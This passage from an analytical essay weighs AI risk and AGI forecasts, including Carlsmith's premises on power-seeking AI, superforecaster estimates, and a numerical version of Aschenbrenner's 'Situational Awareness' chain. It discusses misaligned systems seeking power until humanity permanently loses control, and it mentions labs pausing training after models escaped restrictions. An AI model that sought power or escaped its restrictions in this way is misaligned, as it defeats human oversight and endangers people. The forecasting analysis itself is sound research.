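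Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI learns quickly when a computer can simulate the situation and score the result, as in board games. Elsewhere it has to learn at the pace of the physical world, and they noted that self-driving cars had learned more slowly than human teenagers. Most of the progress since 2023 has been in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, as they would have expected. That progress is weak evidence about learning to care for patients or repair roofs, and almost no evidence about the step on robots. Neither the learning step nor the robot step matters much for the 2024 essay, since AI research happens on computers.

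Whether the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales of AI computing power is fast enough depends on how much computation AGI will need, and critics think Allyn-Feuer and Sanders greatly overestimated the amount.

Regulation has so far been mild, with a voluntary accord rather than binding limits. But the forecasters expected the pressure to grow as AGI came closer, so the quiet early years are poor evidence about the later ones. Laboratories have already paused training after their models escaped restrictions, a kind of AI-caused delay the forecasters didn't emphasise. Those pauses lasted weeks, which is short enough to fit within a 2043 deadline.

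The risks of war, pandemics and depressions build up over the whole period. The chance that none of the three derails progress over 20 years is 60%. If none has done so in the first three and a half years, and the risk is spread evenly, the chance that none will in the remaining years is about 65%.

Suppose a reader raises the estimate for algorithms from 60% to 80% and the one for cost from 16% to 40%, uses the 65%, and leaves the other numbers alone. The forecast more than triples, from 0.4% to about 1.5%, but stays low because it is still multiplied by the estimates for learning, robots and chip production. A reader who thinks capable AI would speed up all three will get a much higher figure, mostly because of that belief.

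### Carlsmith's six premises and the superforecasters

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, and got about 5%. His report forecasts a different outcome from the 2024 essay, but it is a useful test because other people have estimated the same six probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for theirs, and Carlsmith compared them with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

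| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
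| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Dividing the forecast into premises shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. The superforecasters' numbers give the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but give the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Most of that second gap comes from the premise on humanity losing power, which the superforecasters think is one-eighth as likely as he does. Carlsmith considers the final premise largely a matter of ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to them. He changed his view only a little after reading their reviews. Comparing only the totals, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, would not show that the superforecasters thought the early premises more likely than he did.

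The six numbers in the superforecasters' column multiply to about 0.2%, while the median of their answers about all six premises together is 1%. This fivefold difference isn't a reliable measure of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that three forecasters judge two steps. One gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, another gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the third gives 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each step is 0.2, so the medians multiply to 0.04. The forecasters' own products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and their median is 0.16, which is four times as high.

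The superforecasters also gave a 6% probability to a related question, but the gap between 1% and 6% isn't strong evidence that multiplying premises produces low numbers, because the questions differ. The 6% is the probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given that AGI exists by 2070. The 1% has a deadline of 2070 and isn't conditional on anything. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the 6% falls to about 2.4% when the condition is removed. That is about two and a half times the 1%, and the 6% question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen.

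Even this conversion is rough, because the questions define the technology differently. The same group put the chance of the kind of advanced AI in Carlsmith's first premise by 2070 at 80%, and the chance of AGI at 40%. Carlsmith notes that the two figures are technically compatible, though he isn't sure that the definitions differ enough to explain so large a gap. Using many premises may still have introduced some bias, but the 1% and 6% figures aren't enough to determine its size.

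Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the report from the other side in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. His own estimate of about 77% is the product of three probabilities: 85% that the technology arrives in time, 95% that aligning it is hard, and 95% that a catastrophe follows once misaligned systems are in use. The gap between 5% and 77% doesn't come from Soares using fewer steps, because Carlsmith's last three premises could be combined into one without changing his answer. That combined premise would have a probability of 25%, where Soares has 95%. Soares expects governments and companies to respond badly even after clear warnings, and he thinks few systems would be strong enough to do serious damage but weak enough for people to stop.

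Soares also objects to listing what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, as Carlsmith does, because each added premise then makes catastrophe less likely. Soares thinks survival requires a long series of successes, so the list should contain the things that must go right. The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 1 either way, so if the two lists give different answers, at least one contains an overly cautious probability or an unnecessary step.

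Carlsmith accepts that his method may have this bias, and he added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. He still thinks forecasters should divide claims into parts, because an undivided claim can hide how many things it requires. The superforecasters' survey also asked them to estimate the final probability directly, and to say whether and in which direction it differed from the product of their premise estimates. Carlsmith's estimate rose to more than 10% about a year after the report.

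## The whole chain worked through with numbers

The essay's five claims need thresholds and deadlines before anyone can multiply their probabilities or judge afterwards whether a step happened. Without them, two readers who both give an intelligence explosion a 50% chance may mean different events.

### Five events that someone could check

| Step | Event | Essay's date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
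| Compute growth | A developer trains a model with at least 1,000 times GPT-4's effective compute (3 OOMs) | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| AGI | A system can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer at a leading laboratory | 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Intelligence explosion | Algorithms gain at least 4 OOMs within three years of AGI | About a year after AGI | End of 2031 |
| Decisive military advantage | One country could disarm any rival, including China, without serious retaliation | None, but probably the early 2030s | End of 2036 |
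| Government control | The US government decides what the leading laboratories train, where, and who gets access | Late 2026 to 2028 | End of 2036 |

Most of the deadlines are looser than Aschenbrenner's, which raises the probability of his chain. The threshold for the explosion is high enough to exclude ordinary progress, which would add only 3 OOMs in three years even at 1 OOM a year, the fastest estimate for frontier training.

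Outsiders could confirm some of these events much more easily than others. Laboratories might announce AGI, but they rarely publish the efficiency of their models, so an explosion could be under way for months before anyone outside could measure it. A military advantage that nobody uses might leave no public trace. The clearest sign of one would be a nuclear power accepting terms it had always refused.

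Government control should be the easiest to see if it takes the form of the merger Aschenbrenner expects in *Situational Awareness*. Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, but nobody could hide a merger of several famous companies.

### The essay's words on an official scale

Aschenbrenner mostly expresses likelihoods in words, but a calculation needs numbers. US intelligence agencies have an official scale that matches such words to numbers. It appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The scale has seven bands, and analysts who express a likelihood in words must use its terms.

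| Terms in the directive | Probability | Claims in the essay that use them |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | None |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 2 OOMs of raw computation by the end of 2027 |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | A decade of algorithmic progress in under a year, given AGI; an advantage that defeats a nuclear deterrent |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | None |
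| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | None |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | None |

Two of the five claims don't fit the scale. Aschenbrenner calls the government project "inevitable", which is stronger than any term on the scale, since it stops at 99%. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but "plausible" isn't one of the scale's terms. It describes how well a story holds together, and an event with a 10% chance can be as plausible as one with a 70% chance. He uses the same phrase in the chapter on the intelligence explosion, for a jump from AGI to superintelligence in perhaps less than a year.

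The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that an event happens, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. "Strikingly plausible" could mean that AGI by 2027 is quite likely, or that the argument for it is surprisingly good.

Readers can at least calculate what the words allow. Suppose "inevitable" means 95–99% and "strikingly plausible" means anything from 20% to 80%. Multiplying the low ends gives

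0.80 × 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.05

and multiplying the high ends gives 0.48. The essay's own words are therefore consistent with a joint probability anywhere from about 5% to about 48%. The phrase "strikingly plausible" accounts for a factor of four in that range, and the other four terms together account for a factor of 2.6.

Official scales don't determine how people read such words. In a survey published by the CIA, analysts most often put "seems likely" at 70%, within the directive's band. For "undoubtedly", analysts most often said 100% and policymakers 90%, so a reader in government may hear some doubt in "inevitable" that Aschenbrenner did not intend. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework.

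### Three sets of conditional probabilities

The next table gives rough probabilities that three readers might give each step: one who favours the forecast, one in the middle and one who doubts it. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Favourable | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| AGI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
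| Decisive military advantage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Government control | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| All five | 39% | 7% | 0.5% |

The evidence in the earlier sections contradicts seven of these fifteen numbers. The favourable 0.8 for AGI is too high, because Jack Clark's 60% for a system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 is a reasonable upper end. The 0.8 for an explosion is also too high, because estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1 and support a range of 0.3 to 0.7.

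All three estimates for the military advantage are too high. A sympathetic reader who estimated the requirements one at a time got 0.45, and a doubtful reader got 0.03. Taking the midpoint between the two readers on each requirement gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.16.

The probabilities for government control are mostly too low. A 0.3 or 0.5 would be sensible for a government that had just seen AGI, but once the United States has a decisive military advantage, the range is 0.6 to 0.95. The favourable estimate of 0.8 is within that range, but a favourable reader should choose a probability near the top.

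| Step | Range from the evidence | Favourable | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| AGI | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Decisive military advantage | 0.03 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Government control | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All five | | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

The revised joint probabilities are 17%, 3% and 0.1%, all lower than before. They already allow for the correlation between steps.

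Aschenbrenner's own timetable is harder to meet. It requires AGI by the end of 2027 (at most 0.35), five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year after that (at most 0.5), and a military advantage by the end of 2030 (at most 0.2, even for a sympathetic reader). With 0.95 each for compute growth and government control, a sympathetic reader gets about 3%, compared with 17% for the looser version of the chain.

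### Which steps make the difference

The favourable reader's joint probability is about 175 times the sceptical reader's. The second column below shows each step's contribution to that ratio, and its five numbers multiply to 175. The other columns show how the middle reader's 3.0% changes when one step is changed at a time.

| Step | Favourable estimate divided by sceptical estimate | Middle result with the sceptical estimate for this step | Middle result with the favourable estimate for this step |
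|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 1.06 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| AGI | 3 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Intelligence explosion | 2.3 | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Decisive military advantage | 15 | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Government control | 1.6 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

The military advantage is by far the largest source of disagreement, accounting for about half of it on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for numbers that are multiplied together. AGI and the explosion account for most of the rest.

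Compute growth accounts for almost none of the difference between optimists and sceptics, because both use the same measurements. The trends in raw computation and algorithms add up to 4.4 OOMs over the four years to the end of 2027, far above the threshold of 3. At that pace the total would have reached about 3.3 by December 2026, so developers have probably passed the threshold already, though they haven't published the figures to confirm this.

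This is partly a result of where the threshold is. If the step required Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, readers would disagree over compute growth about as much as they do over the explosion. The joint probability would also fall, since it would exclude futures in which AGI arrives after only 4 OOMs.

A reader who takes the favourable numbers for the three technical steps and the sceptical numbers for the two political ones gets a joint probability of 0.7%, while a reader with the opposite views gets 2.3%. People who argue mainly about when AGI will arrive may be surprised that the technical optimist gets the lower figure.

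### When a step is confirmed

When a step happens, its probability becomes 1 and the joint probability rises.

| Steps confirmed | Favourable | Middle | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Compute growth | 18% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Compute growth and AGI | 30% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Those two and an explosion | 43% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Those three and a military advantage | 95% | 80% | 60% |

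Confirming compute growth would barely change the joint probability. The arrival of AGI would double the middle reader's figure, but even an intelligence explosion would leave it at 13%, because the least certain step would still remain.

Confirming a step also raises the marginal probabilities of later steps that share its causes. Before AGI arrives, the middle reader's marginal probability of an explosion is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.24, if an explosion can't happen without the two earlier steps. After AGI arrives, it rises to 0.50. Her conditional probability of an explosion given AGI was already 0.50, so she should not change it.

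But *how* a step happens can change the conditional probabilities. If AGI arrived in 2027 after unusually rapid progress in algorithms, the return to research would look higher than expected, and the middle reader might raise her 0.5 to 0.6, which would raise the joint probability from 6.4% to 7.7%. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028 only because a company had spent enormous sums on chips, she might lower the 0.5 to 0.4, which would reduce the joint probability to 5.1%.

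If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the joint probability of this version falls to zero. That wouldn't refute a later version of the forecast, which would need new deadlines and new numbers.

### June 2024 and December 2026

The middle reader can also estimate what she should have thought when the essay came out. Hindsight can bias any such estimate, so the 2024 figures below are rough.

| Step | June 2024 | December 2026 |
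|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| AGI | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decisive military advantage | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Government control | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| All five | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The AGI probability changes most. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes of human work. Two and a half years later, models could do software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. General expectations in 2024 were also much more cautious than his. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median year for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That is a much harder test than AI research alone, so 0.25 by 2028 for AI research was not a cautious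 estimate.

The probability of an explosion stays at 0.5 because the new evidence is mixed. Laboratories report that AI does far more of their research, but the feedback Cunningham and colleagues measured in 2026 was still too weak to sustain itself.

The probability of the military step falls because the United States seems a little less likely to keep its lead, at 0.6 instead of 0.75. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that the government scrapped a rule restricting the spread of AI chips in May 2025. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten such controls.

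The probability of government control falls slightly. The Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025, invoked the Manhattan Project and set the national laboratories to work on AI-assisted science. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its model Claude became the first authorised to run on classified networks. But none of this gave the government control over what the companies train. The fall is small only because this probability is conditional on a military advantage that would require heavy state involvement. The probability of control by the end of 2028, given AGI alone, should have fallen further, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.3.

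The changes in the technical steps alone would have raised the joint probability from 1.8% to 4.0%, but the changes in the political steps lowered it to 3.0%. A reader could therefore think Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done very well and still find the whole chain only slightly more likely than before.

One of his dated forecasts has come due, but nobody can score it. Axios quoted his June 2024 warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 with strong suspicions of a leak but no public proof.

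Sarma and colleagues suggest specific events that should make people revise their expectations for the technical steps, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026. Other laboratories may count differently, but if Anthropic's figure reached 50%, that would be a good time to raise the middle reader's 0.5 for AGI.

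### Routes that skip steps

The 3% is the probability that all five steps happen. The probability of the last step, government control, is much higher because a government can take over for other reasons and at other times.

Reasons for a government AGI project already exist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing their models' weights without government help. The paper also notes that the state's absence from AI development is unusual for a technology this important, since governments helped develop nuclear weapons, space travel and telecommunications. Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is enough to require a government project. If he is right, the project requires only that officials expect AI to be valuable enough to steal, even without an intelligence explosion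 or a military advantage.

The middle reader can add up the routes to control. Each row is a future in which the chain stops at a different point. The chances of control in the third column are illustrative values that fit the ranges in the earlier section on politics.

| How far the technical and military steps get | Probability | Chance of government control in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
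| No AGI by the end of 2028 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| AGI but no explosion | 0.238 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| An explosion but no decisive advantage | 0.200 | 0.4 | 0.080 |
| A decisive advantage | 0.038 | 0.8 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.21 |

Government control has a probability of 21%, seven times that of the whole chain. If the government did take over the laboratories, the middle reader should raise her probability for the chain from 3% to 0.030 / 0.21, or about 14%. Aschenbrenner would have been right about the takeover, but there would still be about a six in seven chance that at least one of the earlier steps had failed.

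*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the essay, challenges the numbers in the third column. It finds the essay's premises about compute, AGI and their importance to military competition believable, but argues that a state takeover doesn't follow from them. A reader who agreed might halve the chance of control in the first three rows, which would lower the total to 12%. The last row could stay the same, because a technology can be essential to military competition without giving anyone the power to disarm a rival.

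Routes that skip steps in the chain add less to the probability of the other outcomes. One country could gain a decisive military advantage without an intelligence explosion by staying ahead through years of ordinary progress, but rivals would have time to catch up. If the chance of such an advantage is 0.03 in futures with AGI and no explosion, this route adds only 0.007 to the chain's 0.038. The total, 0.045, is close to the probability of the chain alone.

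### What each recommendation needs

*Situational Awareness* also argues for several policies. None of them depends on the last step of the chain, in which the government takes over, because a prediction that it will isn't a reason why it should. The probabilities in this table are the middle reader's.

| Recommendation | Steps it depends on | Joint probability of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| Build the power stations and data centres in the United States | Compute growth | 0.95 |
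| Protect algorithmic secrets now | Compute growth and AGI | 0.48 |
| Protect the weights of AGI-level models from foreign states | Compute growth and AGI, and more urgently an explosion | 0.48, or 0.24 with an explosion |
| Merge the laboratories into a government-run project | Compute growth, AGI, an explosion and a military advantage | 0.04 |
| Use an American lead in superintelligence to enforce nonproliferation | The same four | 0.04 |

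The case for better security depends only on the early steps in the chain, but the work has to start before anyone can confirm them. Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes model weights, which matter most once they belong to an AGI-level model, from the algorithmic secrets that the laboratories are already developing. RAND explains that the secrets are harder to protect because a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, while its ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Stealing those ideas could save a thief years of work.

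*AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* puts most laboratories at security level 2 or 3 and says that stopping a determined major state requires level 5, which could take five years of research and development. At that pace, a company that started in December 2026 would reach level 5 at the end of 2031. One that waited for AGI to arrive at the end of 2028 would reach it at the end of 2033, two years after the deadline for an explosion.

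Strong security also slows research, which the table leaves out. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers waiting for permission to run experiments or use tools, and unable to run some experiments at all. Slower research at the American companies would shorten the lead that security is meant to protect. Strong security still makes sense if theft would hurt the companies more than the delays do.

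Other proposals also depend only on the early steps. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries secure their own supplies of AI chips and drones, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off anyone who depends on its factories. That danger exists whether or not AGI arrives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants defence officials, the intelligence agencies and others to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. It also wants to keep international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research possible, which is worth doing even if an intelligence explosion is only a possibility.

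The case for a government-run project depends on far more of the forecasts. Some of Aschenbrenner's reasons for it, such as espionage, depend only on the early steps, but a security partnership would address those without a merger. His reasons for a single chain of command, including the risk of a coup by company heads, depend on the later steps.

Readers would be using the wrong number if they opposed better security because the whole chain has a 3% probability, or supported a merger because AGI has a probability of about a half.

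### Low probabilities and high stakes

A small probability can still justify action if the loss is large enough. The simplest rule is to act when the probability of the loss, multiplied by the amount the action would save, exceeds the action's cost. At a probability of 0.48, protecting the laboratories is worthwhile if it would save a little more than twice its cost. At 0.04, the government project would have to save about 26 times its cost. That multiple is about 6 for the favourable reader and about 620 for the sceptical reader.

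Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 11 September even if they think such events are unlikely. They suggest using AGI forecasts in the same way, to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Under Directive 203, analysts should likewise examine alternatives when an improbable event could have a large effect.

The rule assumes that the action would work, but often nobody knows whether it would. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters can help by answering conditional questions, such as how likely China is to steal a leading model with and without level 5 security.

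The rule also leaves out harm that the action itself might cause, including small chances of large losses. Suppose the steps behind the government project have a probability of 0.038 and would lead to a loss of 100 units, which the project has an even chance of preventing. The expected benefit is 0.038 × 100 × 0.5, or 1.9 units. If the project costs 1 unit, it looks worthwhile. But if the sight of a national project also raises the chance of a war by 2 percentage points, and the war would cause a loss of 100 units too, the total expected cost is 1 + 0.02 × 100, or 3 units, which is more than the expected benefit.

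Rivals might respond to such a project with sabotage. *Against Aschenbrenner* also argues that telling the story as a contest between nations makes the dangerous world in that story more likely. It draws on a study by Nathan Sears, who found that governments failed to eliminate grave threats in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than dangers to all humanity. If this is right, acting on the forecast changes the probability that it comes true.

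Aschenbrenner answers that China would compete anyway. In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a two-year lead would give the United States time to slow down for safety, but a two-month lead would not. He thinks doing nothing could be the more dangerous course. The disagreement depends on what China would do if the United States held back, and the chain includes no probability for that.

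Sarma and colleagues note that decisions depend on aims, budgets and tolerance for risk as well as stakes and probabilities, so two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose differently. Many unlikely disasters also compete for the same money, and someone who considers only one of them will usually conclude that more should be spent on it.

How easily the government could undo a policy matters too, especially when the chain's probability might be 17% or 0.1%. If officials test security guidelines in one facility and the later steps never happen, they lose little. Merged companies would be much harder to separate, and by then the government might not want to.
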